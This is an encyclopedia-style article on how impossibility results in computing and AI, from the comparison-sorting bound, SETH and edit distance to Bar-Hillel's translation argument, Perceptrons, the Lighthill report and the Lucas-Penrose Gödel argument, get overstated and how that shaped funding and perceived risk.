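# Overstated claims that AI cannot do something, and their effect on perceived risk and policy

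## What a limits result says and how it is overstated

Since the 1960s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and neighbouring fields have published limits results, which are theorems or experiments that bound what some class of machines can do. An impossibility claim is a public statement that AI cannot do something. It may be based on a limits result, a weak one, or none at all. In 1969 such claims were about the perceptron, an early kind of neural network, and in 2025 they were about a set of language models that a team at Apple tested on puzzles. An impossibility claim is overstated when it is broader than the result cited to support it. Often the theorem is correct but people repeat an incorrect version of it.

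Some of these claims concern narrow skills such as arithmetic. Others concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. How much people should worry about AGI depends partly on whether it is possible.

### The parts of a limits result

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines an impossibility theorem as one that demonstrates that a problem "cannot be solved as described in the claim". The theorem therefore applies only to the problem as described. A full description specifies a machine, the resources it may use, the task and its possible inputs, the standard of success, and any unproved assumption on which the argument rests.

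The machine in a theorem is a mathematical model, in effect a list of permitted operations, and it may be much weaker than the computers people own. Resources are things like time, memory or training examples. A problem is intractable when a machine could solve it in principle, but the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem to be available. Trying every setting of 30 on-off switches takes about a billion trials, which a computer can do quickly, but 300 switches would take more trials than there are atoms in the observable universe. Undecidable is a stronger term, and means that no single program can answer a question correctly for every input, however long it runs. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop, though many individual cases are easy, such as a program that prints one word and ends.

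Theorists usually measure a problem's difficulty in the worst case, meaning on its hardest input, which may never occur in practice. The choice of inputs can matter more than anything else in the theorem. The "no free lunch" theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, show that all learning algorithms perform equally well if every conceivable problem is equally likely. Real-world problems have structure, so some algorithms perform better than others on them.

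A limits result may define success as perfection or as something looser. It may also be conditional, meaning that it holds only if an unproved conjecture is true.

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort more than forty results by the mechanism behind them. Some are limits on deduction, meaning what anyone can prove with certainty. Others are limits on induction, because a finite amount of experience fits many different models. In a third group, which they call indistinguishability, different causes produce the same data, so no amount of data can separate them. The remaining groups are intractability and tradeoffs, where no option is best on every count. Their table also shows whether each result has been proved and, for some, under what conditions. For example, the entry for the law of requisite variety, a theorem about control, includes the note "under perfect information and infinite speed", a condition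 few readers would guess from a headline.

### Sorting: a theorem and its counterexample

Computing courses teach a small example of a limits result in which every part is explicit. Erik Demaine, lecturing in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Counting Sort, Radix Sort, Lower Bounds for Sorting*, introduced it as "theorem, proof, counterexample". The task is to put n items in order. The machine may evaluate the items only by comparing two at a time to learn which is larger. The amount of work is the number of comparisons, ignoring all other steps, such as moving items. An algorithm succeeds if it sorts the items correctly whatever order they start in.

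The proof treats each possible run of the algorithm as a path through a tree. Each comparison is a fork with two branches, and each run ends at a leaf, which holds the final order. There are n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) ways to shuffle n distinct items, and each needs its own answer, so the tree must have at least n! leaves. A tree h levels deep has at most 2^h leaves, so 2^h must be at least n!, and h must be at least log₂(n!). This is a worst-case bound, because h is the number of comparisons on the input that needs the most. Three items have six possible orders, and log₂(6) is about 2.58, so at least three comparisons are necessary. A million items need at least about 18.5 million comparisons.

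The bound grows roughly as n log n. The written notes to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Linear-Time Sorting* (2011) show this by keeping only the larger half of the factors in n!. Each of these is at least n/2, so the logarithm of n! is at least (n/2) log₂(n/2). The proof doesn't depend on any conjecture. Stanford's *Sorting Lower Bounds, Counting Sort, and Radix Sort* (2026) points out that the n log n growth also applies to randomized algorithms.

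If the million items are exam marks, whole numbers from 0 to 100, they can be sorted with 101 buckets, one for each mark. Each paper goes into the bucket for its mark, and the buckets are then joined in order. This method, called counting sort, never compares two papers. Its running time grows as n + r for n papers and r possible marks, so the job takes roughly a million placements instead of 18.5 million comparisons. Counting sort is much faster for small integers, but it becomes impractical when r is enormous. Sorting a thousand sixteen-digit card numbers this way would take ten quadrillion buckets.

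The theorem covers only algorithms that sort by comparing elements, so it remains true even though the broader claim "sorting cannot be faster" is false. The Stanford notes recommend a habit that would prevent a good deal of trouble elsewhere, which is to ask of any lower bound proved in a restricted model whether some algorithm falls outside that model.

### A bound that rested on a conjecture

Unlike the sorting bound, many of the best-known limits in computing depend on unproven assumptions. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another (from "book" to "back" takes two). Biologists would like to compute it for whole genomes, but the usual method's running time grows as the square of the length. In 2015 Artūrs Bačkurs and Piotr Indyk of MIT proved that no substantially better method exists if the strong exponential time hypothesis, or SETH,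 is true. SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of finding a setting of n true-or-false variables that makes a logical formula true. It is the conjecture that, for formulas with long enough clauses, no algorithm does appreciably better in the worst case than trying all 2^n settings.

The paper's title included the condition "unless SETH is false", but the Boston Globe's headline left it out: "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution That Doesn't Exist" (reported in Quanta Magazine's *A New Map Traces the Limits of Computation*, 2015). Indyk conceded that "strong evidence" would have been more accurate.

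Researchers disagreed about how strong the evidence was for the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, wrote in 2016 that the only evidence for SETH was that nobody had yet found a fast enough algorithm, and that most progress over the previous forty years had come from clever new algorithms. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he believed SETH was false. Lance Fortnow replied to Vardi in "The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions" (2016), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. He agreed that no one could be completely confident in such assumptions, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them in the near future.

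Ten years later, in October 2026, AI systems disproved SETH by refuting a weaker conjecture that it implies, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a form of satisfiability, must grow as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. An internal Claude model found the algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and OpenAI published its own algorithm.

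Bačkurs and Indyk's implication is still a correct theorem, but its premise has been refuted, so it no longer supports the conclusion that edit distance has no much faster method. As Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), this does not make the conclusion false. Gasarch had drafted a list of reasons for believing two related conjectures before they were also refuted, and he published the outdated draft in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His first reason was that many people had tried and failed to beat them, which he added is "not mathematical evidence".

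Saying that satisfiability is now easy would be just as much of an overstatement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the paper's own parameters that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search below 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to improve on brute force.

### How a claim comes to be wider than its result

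In the sorting case, the theorem describes a weaker machine than the ones people build. The same thing happens with language models, which produce text one piece at a time. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece, and theorists have proved limits on what it can work out in that single step. But current models commonly write intermediate text before the answer, called a chain of thought, and each extra piece of text adds more computation. Many can also write and run code. A limit proved for a model without these abilities doesn't automatically apply to a model that has them.

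Another mistake is to treat the worst case as the usual case. Complexity theorists rarely make it. Scott Aaronson has compared worst-case analysis to the frictionless surfaces of physics, a deliberate simplification, and he treats it as common knowledge that a problem can be hard in general but easy on the instances that come up in practice. Newspaper readers have no reason to know this, and will naturally assume that "no efficient algorithm exists" applies to ordinary inputs.

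People make a different error with experiments when they treat a failed test as a barrier. A test shows only that certain systems failed at certain tasks in a certain set-up. The set-up may be to blame (critics of the Apple puzzles argued that some answers were too long for the models to write out), or next year's systems may pass. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at multiplying large numbers, and that AI was a long way from filling in and verifying the informal proofs in his papers. He quoted the passage in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) and admitted that he had failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves in under five years. He was right not to call this impossible, but he overestimated how long it would take.

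A limits result is also overstated when "some errors" is taken to mean "useless". No program can decide for every other program whether it will stop, yet programmers routinely check their code for endless loops and often find them. Brcic and Yampolskiy make a similar point about a theorem on the unpredictability of superhuman AI, which rules out precise and consistent prediction but not imperfect predictions that are good enough. Any theorem about hallucination, the false statements that a language model presents as fact, can be overstated in the same way, because a proof that the rate cannot be zero does not establish whether it is one in three or one in a million.

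A claim may also omit a condition, as the Globe's headline did. The survey includes Yampolskiy's own theorem on the uncontrollability of AI, which its table marks as holding "under degenerate conditions". The proof concerns explicit control, where the machine takes its orders literally. The same argument implies that nobody could have that kind of control over another human being, or over themselves. Without those details, "AI is uncontrollable" sounds like a finding about every AI and every way of steering it.

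Finally, the proof may be faulty, which leaves the claim unproven, though it may still be true. Proof checkers such as Lean verify each step of a formal proof, which guards against this fault but not the others, since a valid proof can be about the wrong machine. Someone still has to read the statement being proved and judge what it means. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation of ETH and found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound.

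Later work can qualify a claim by showing that it holds only under narrower conditions, or overturn it by showing that it is false or that its proof is invalid. Counting sort overturns the claim that "sorting cannot be faster", but the theorem about comparisons still holds. The claim about edit distance has needed qualifying since it appeared, but nobody has overturned it yet.

### From paper to policy

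Impossibility claims bear on risk because a machine that cannot do X cannot do harm by doing X. If AI cannot plan, for example, it cannot plan an attack. This inference is sound, but it covers only the harms that need the missing ability. The same limit can lower one risk and raise another, since a system that cannot read X-rays reliably is dangerous in a hospital that relies on it to do so. Some limits results are themselves a reason for alarm. The theorems that Brcic and Yampolskiy regard as most damaging to AI safety rule out any 100% guarantee of security, but they do not show that safety is hopeless, since the survey concludes that probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

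The concern about overstated claims is mainly that they falsely reassure people. This concern assumes a chain of causes. Researchers publish a paper, and a press office, a journalist or a popular online account turns it into a headline that leaves out the conditions. Readers come to think AI is less capable than it is, so their risk perception (their judgement of how likely and how serious a harm is) falls. Policymakers see the same headlines and answer to the same public, so they think they have longer to act, and regulatory urgency falls too. Each step needs its own evidence, because people may disbelieve a headline, or believe it and worry no less, and public worry may change without any change in the law.

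The edit-distance story shows how easily claims about the effects of overstated coverage remain guesswork. Williams told Quanta Magazine that if a funding agency believed the Globe's headline, he saw no reason why it would ever pay for work on the problem again. His fear is reasonable, but he named no agency that had cut a grant. Fortnow, in his Computational Complexity reply to Vardi, argued instead that stories that are not completely accurate can still win the public's interest in theoretical computer science, and then "we all win", but he had no measurements either.

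## Machine translation, perceptrons and the Lighthill report

Ryan Williams worried that a headline might persuade funding agencies to give up on a problem. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, agencies did withdraw from three lines of AI research (machine translation, neural networks and general-purpose robots) after critics argued that the work could not reach its goal. The critics were right about a good deal, and they were often responding to promises that researchers or newspapers had exaggerated. It is harder to establish whether their arguments caused the agencies to withdraw.

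### The box in the pen

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The demonstration made the front page of the New York Times. According to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, it led people to expect high-quality automatic translation soon.

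Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, was one of the first people to work on machine translation full time. His *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), written for the US Office of Naval Research, advised against aiming for translation that was both fully automatic and of high quality. His best-known argument, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), was an appendix to a later survey.

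Bar-Hillel's argument uses a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." In English, a pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into most languages has to choose between them. Readers choose the playpen at once because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

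Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, thought that enough of the words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. Nothing in the story gives the sizes of pens and boxes, so a machine could take in the whole paragraph, or a whole book, and still lack the fact it needed.

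Bar-Hillel's colleagues first asked why one couldn't simply give the machine that knowledge. He called the idea "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People work out such facts on the spot instead of storing them. He granted that a machine might be able to make the same inferences, but said that nobody had seriously proposed a way to get it to make them when a person would.

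That concession is hard to reconcile with the word "imaginable". Bar-Hillel had good evidence that nobody in 1960 knew how to write the program, which was a strong reason to doubt success within a few years but a weak reason to doubt it within sixty. He was also inconsistent about the timescale. In the body of the essay he ruled out success for "the foreseeable future", but Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that it seemed "quite certain" to a growing minority, himself included, that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators' work.

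He also set a high standard of success. He did not know how often sentences like his occur, and admitted that a scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they sometimes occur, anyone who promises the quality of a qualified translator must employ a human editor to check the output. He warned against being impressed by partial progress. Suppose that each word of a twenty-word Russian sentence has two possible English renderings on average, which gives tens of thousands of combinations. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four has cut the total to 3⁴, or 81. This reduction overstates the program's progress, because the four remaining words are the difficult ones. He wanted researchers to stop waiting for full automation and build systems in which people and machines shared the job. One section of the 1960 survey,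 *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, is about how soon such systems could be on the market.

Language models now translate the sentence about the pen correctly. They learned facts about pens and boxes from vast amounts of text, so nobody had to compile the encyclopedia. Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but he was wrong that no imaginable program could have it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus built a much broader case against AI on a similar point.

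### Why the money for translation stopped

The yearly budgets in *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), do not show the fall in spending after 1960 that would be expected if Bar-Hillel's argument had deterred the agencies. The US Air Force, the largest funder, cut its spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, but then spent just over $2 million in 1964. The Navy, whose research office had commissioned Bar-Hillel's 1959 report, tripled its spending from $50,000 in 1961 to $150,000 in 1964.

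The National Academy of Sciences had set up the committee in April 1964, under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. It found that no one had translated general scientific text by machine without human editing, and that no one was about to. In one set of tests, people reading unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

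Editing machine translations made them more accurate but removed the savings. The Air Force's edited translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, against $33 from outside contractors, and the average document took 109 days. The government's Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per thousand words of English and, in the committee's view, did the job better and faster. There was also no shortage of translators, and the committee saw no point in meeting "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation". The Service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 in a typical month.

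ALPAC was not arguing that machine translation is impossible, and would have had little reason to count translators if it had thought so. It called early success very unlikely but admitted that nobody could rule it out. It printed a letter from Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, though nobody yet had the basic knowledge it required. Yngve had written elsewhere that the field had run into a "semantic barrier", since a machine would have to understand what it was translating. Bar-Hillel had raised the same difficulty, so his argument, or at least the problem behind it, probably did influence the committee's view. The members still thought it wise to continue the research for the sake of science, and Pierce proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for the study of language by computer.

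That part of the advice had little influence. According to Hutchins (1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial US government funding for machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that the field was hopeless. Researchers came to see an interest in it as almost shameful. Yet the committee had considered only the needs of American scientists and officials, mostly for translations from Russian, and not what businesses elsewhere might want.

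Hutchins also thinks that people exaggerate the report's effect. Georgetown's project, which the committee criticized in particular, had received no money since 1963. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and Harvard's in 1964. Others continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. He faults the committee for comparing general-purpose systems, some of them still experimental, with the polished output of the 1954 demonstration system, which was designed for a small set of sentences. He also estimates that American research on machine translation had cost closer to $12 or $13 million than the $20 million that the committee reported and others have repeated since.

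The report very probably ended much of the funding, since the agencies had asked for advice on what to support and the committee's advice was unfavourable. But the committee based that advice on cost, quality and lack of demand, and those who took it to mean that machine translation could not be done misread it.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

In July 1958 the ONR held a press conference in Washington for the perceptron, a machine invented by Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory that learned to classify patterns. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt had demonstrated, on an IBM computer simulating the perceptron, that it could learn whether a square lay on the left or the right of its field of view, and it was correct in 97 of 100 trials. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical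 Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that the perceptron classified patterns by how far they overlapped on its grid of sensors, not by their shape. It could not have told squares from triangles of similar size if both had appeared at random on either side.

Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but his own claims had encouraged them. According to the Times, he told reporters that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and in 1959 he wrote that the machine was "capable of having original ideas". He was more careful in his technical work, and Olazaran found that he often stressed the limits of his systems.

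Marvin Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, argued with him at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Minsky was a leader of symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. In about 1963 he and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert began a mathematical study of what perceptrons could not do, which they published in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, partly because he and Minsky thought money and effort were being wasted on neural networks.

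The best-known limit concerns exclusive-or, or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and is 0 otherwise. A single threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. With weights w₁ and w₂, computing XOR would require four things at once:

- for inputs (0, 0), output 0: 0 ≤ θ
- for inputs (1, 0), output 1: w₁ > θ
- for inputs (0, 1), output 1: w₂ > θ
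- for inputs (1, 1), output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first means that θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ and w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth, so no weights satisfy all four inequalities and training cannot find any that work.

Adding one unit solves the problem. In a network that Olazaran describes, both inputs go to the output unit with weight 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. A hidden unit, which sits between input and output, switches on only when both inputs are on, which it can do with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. Its connection to the output unit has weight −2, which cancels the two inputs when they are both on.

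| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Neural network researchers already knew in the early 1960s that hidden units could do such things, but they lacked a good method for training them. The weights here were chosen by hand, which is easy for a network with five connections but impractical for one that has to recognise faces.

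The main theorems in *Perceptrons* are about a more capable machine than a single threshold unit. A grid of input points, called the retina, feeds a layer of detectors, and a final unit takes a weighted vote of their outputs. The machine learns only the weights of the vote. Each detector can compute any function of the points connected to it, but it can be connected to only some of the points on the retina. The order of the perceptron is the largest number of points connected to any one detector. Minsky and Papert needed some such restriction because a detector connected to the whole retina could compute the answer on its own, and there would be no limits to prove.

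One theorem is about parity, which is whether the number of active points is odd. XOR is parity for two points. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one detector is connected to every point of the retina. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 had 400 input points and allowed each detector up to 40 connections, so it could not compute parity over its whole retina.

To sketch the proof, suppose that the retina has n points and each detector sees at most k of them. Parity depends only on how many points are active, so rearranging the points never changes the right answer. One can therefore average the machine's weighted sum over every rearrangement, and the average will still fall on the correct side of the threshold. This average is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of active points. For the machine to compute parity, the average must be below the threshold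 when m is 0, above it when m is 1, below it when m is 2, and so on up to n. It must therefore cross the threshold n times, but a polynomial of degree at most k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

A second theorem concerns connectedness, meaning whether the active points form one figure or several. The necessary order grows without limit as the retina gets larger. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some detectors would each have to take input from many hundreds of points. Both problems are hard for a perceptron because the answer depends on the whole picture, while a perceptron is meant to add up local evidence. An ordinary program can compute parity by going through the points one at a time and flipping a single bit for each active one.

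These theorems are correct, but they apply only to machines with a single layer of trainable weights and detectors that receive only part of the input. The bound on sorting by comparisons is similarly limited to algorithms that sort by comparing items.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several trainable layers. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to them, and although they thought the question worth researching, their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension would prove "sterile". They added that someone might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem, a proof that a training method will arrive at a solution. The passage is carefully worded and clearly an opinion, but many readers thought the book had shown that neural networks in general were a dead end. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block protested in a 1970 review that no enthusiast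 would regard the machine in the book as a typical perceptron, and that the capabilities of other perceptrons were "still mostly unexplored".

### Did the book end neural network research?

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the usual account, in which *Perceptrons* ended neural network research, is a product of later events. As symbolic AI gained institutions, money and authority, its supporters came to read the book as proof that researchers had to abandon neural networks, though the text itself did not require that reading.

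The dates in his earlier thesis support him. By 1969, two of the three main American groups had left neural network research. Bernard Widrow's group had turned to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems, where its methods were working well. The Stanford Research Institute gave up its neural network project when funding ran out in 1966 and moved on to the mobile robot Shakey, a symbolic AI project. Only Rosenblatt's group was still building perceptrons, and he was short of money. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding at the ONR, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding "well before" the book appeared.

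Denicoff put the ONR's funds at about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which backed symbolic AI, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Accounts of Rosenblatt's funding differ. At a memorial for him in 1971, the head of biological sciences at Cornell recalled grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which had "melted like summer snow". He blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that restricted military research money to work with direct military relevance. Growth in overall American science funding had slowed since about 1965. More money might not have helped much anyway. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the ONR, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

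The book came too late to start the decline, but the criticism in it may well have contributed, because many of the arguments were already circulating by the mid-1960s. Minsky had advised the Stanford Research Institute, and one of his students joined the group there as it changed direction. Charles Rosen, who worked on the group's neural networks, recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

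Olazaran assumes that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, so he looks to alliances and institutions to explain how this one was settled. His interviews also support a simpler explanation. The machines had performed disappointingly on hard tasks, and nobody had a satisfactory way to train more than one layer. The sceptics were right about that limit at the time.

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986, overcame this obstacle. (Paul Werbos had described the method in a 1974 thesis, which got little notice.) A threshold unit is difficult to train because a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, so there is no sign of which way to adjust it. Backpropagation needs units whose output rises smoothly instead of jumping from 0 to 1. The error at the output then varies smoothly with every weight, and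 calculus gives the direction in which to change each one. The calculation starts at the output layer and works backwards, using each layer's result to get the result for the layer before it. Training then adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process with more examples. A network can learn XOR this way, including how to use its hidden units, which nobody has specified in advance.

In the expanded 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert maintained that the book's lessons still applied. They argued that backpropagation improves a network in small steps and isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution. It had succeeded on small problems, but the theorems on parity and connectedness had shown how steeply the demands on a network can grow with the size of the input. In *One AI or Many?* (republished by Daily Papert), Papert mocked the standard history as a fairytale in which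 he had a part. He also complained that AI researchers had used the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, although over half of it was about what perceptrons could do. Olazaran remarks that neural networks were back in favour by then, and that Minsky and Papert had an interest in distancing themselves from the field's earlier rejection.

Minsky and Papert's question about scale was fair in 1988. Nobody has since found a general guarantee that backpropagation will reach the best solution, but it works in practice without one. Today's language models are multilayer networks with billions of weights, trained by backpropagation, so the judgement that extending perceptrons to multiple layers would be sterile was clearly wrong. Theorists still use the same style of theorem, and now prove comparable bounds for transformers, the kind of network on which most language models are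 built.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's head asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) drew on two months of reading, letters and conversations. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, observed in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill listed many authors he had consulted but cited no specific papers.

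Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was practical automation, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had some respectable achievements, and he was even open to research on neural networks as models of memory and classification. Category B was "building robots", which for him included programs that played games, solved puzzles or moved blocks around an imaginary table top. It was meant to link the other two, and he doubted whether it had accomplished anything that justified the work.

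Lighthill singled out one general cause for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine items grows far faster than the number of items a program has to consider. In chess, for example, if a player has about 30 legal moves in each position, looking ahead ten moves (five for each side) means examining 30¹⁰, or roughly 590 trillion, lines of play. A computer ten times as fast could not look one move further in the same time. This is why Lighthill thought that better hardware would not rescue methods for proving theorems or solving problems in general.

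The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a program that tries everything. A program can often get the same result with less work. In chess, once it has found one good reply to a move, it can stop examining the other replies. If it considers moves in the most favourable order, it finds the same best move after examining roughly the square root of the full number of lines, which here is about 24 million. The explosion therefore limits exhaustive search, and it would take a further argument to show that it limits machines.

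Lighthill also recognized that programs could avoid the combinatorial explosion by using heuristics, by which he meant stored knowledge about the problem from human experience. But he argued that such a program depended on human intelligence and worked only in the narrow area for which people had supplied the knowledge, so no general method could avoid the explosion. This argument is better than the appeal to large numbers alone, and it was largely correct for the programs of 1973.

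Lighthill's argument leaves a gap, because a machine might acquire the knowledge for itself. He considered this and dismissed it on the evidence of the day. Programs that learned to recognise spoken words could manage little more than the ten digits, which he again put down to the combinatorial explosion. He described the recognition of handwriting as "completely out of reach" and money spent on recognising ordinary speech as "wholly wasted". Networks that learn from examples now do both routinely. Krisyotam Wiki's *Lighthill report* notes that chess programs then played at amateur level. Lighthill expected category B to disappear within 25 years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with a great deal of human chess knowledge built in, much as his argument would require. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules and learned to play better than any human by playing against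 itself, which his argument did not allow for.

Lighthill too was responding to inflated promises. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he thought it wise to compare such forecasts with earlier ones. He also cited the 1966 American review of machine translation as evidence that enormous sums had produced very little. He was using one negative report to support another, even though the 1966 review was mostly about the price of translations.

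The Lighthill report is more directly linked to funding decisions than *Perceptrons* is. The council commissioned it to help decide on funding applications, and an overview published with the Lighthill text credits it with a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the council itself, lasting almost a decade. The overview made that judgement in hindsight and gives no yearly budgets to compare. The council was also probably dissatisfied with the work it was funding before the report, since it sought an outside opinion. American agencies also cut robotics funding in the 1970s, including for Shakey. Olazaran connects those cuts with Lighthill's report, but ARPA was by then under separate pressure to show military results.

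Research in Britain continued at a lower level in the meantime. The council's successor reviewed the subject again at a meeting in September 1982, and the meeting's findings became part of the Alvey Programme, a national computing effort that restored large-scale public funding for British AI.

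## Arguments from Gödel, Turing and complex systems

Lighthill judged the programs of 1973, and Minsky and Papert proved theorems about one kind of network. Other critics have made claims about every possible computer. Some conclude that machines will never match people, so there is nothing to fear, while others conclude that nobody could ever make a powerful AI safe.

### The sentence a machine cannot prove

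A formal system is a fixed list of axioms, or starting assumptions, with fixed rules for deriving further statements. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any such system S that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in S". If S proved G, that proof could be checked within S, so S would also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if S is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, G has no proof in S. This is what G states, so G is true.

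The Oxford philosopher Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. He reasoned that a machine has a finite number of parts and follows definite rules, so one could write down its operation as a formal system. That system has a sentence G, which the machine can never produce as a truth. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, and so can do something the machine cannot. The person is therefore not that machine.

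Adding G to the axioms only produces a new machine with a new unprovable sentence. A routine that adds such sentences forever has the same problem, because the routine is itself a definite rule and the enlarged system therefore has its own unprovable sentence. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent specifies a machine, Lucas finds a sentence it cannot prove, and the opponent may revise the machine as often as he likes.

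Lucas accepted that machines might one day outdo people in nearly every respect, and called the question he said they could not answer "niggling". He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated machine might begin to have a mind of its own, though he wrote that it would then no longer count as a machine in his sense. His argument therefore leaves room for artificial minds, and he drew no conclusion about whether they would be dangerous.

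The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out the later version in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F.
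3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But if the supposition is correct, she reasons exactly as F′ does, so F′ can establish the sentence after all.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures her reasoning.

Penrose then argued that consciousness must arise from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Most of his critics focused on his argument from Gödel, since there is little reason to accept the physics without it.

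### Knowing that one is consistent

A person can prove only that if S is consistent, then G is true. A machine that can do ordinary arithmetic can prove the same conditional statement about itself. To assert G outright, the person must also know that S is consistent, which means knowing that their own reasoning is consistent if S is supposed to represent it. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A person who was in fact a machine would therefore be unable to prove it either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the problem of consistency with Lucas before the paper appeared.

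Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people are selective about what they believe. He also thought people must assume they are consistent in order to think. But a contradiction may go unnoticed for a long time, as Lucas admitted happened with early set theory, and an assumption people need to make may still be false.

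Penrose needs a stronger premise, that mathematicians know their reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers considered this the weakest step in the argument. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a counterexample. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error in it until 1890. Penrose answered that such mistakes are correctable and that only "unassailable" truths count, but McDermott found the term too vague. A mathematician in 1885 probably could not have known that Kempe's theorem was not yet unassailable.

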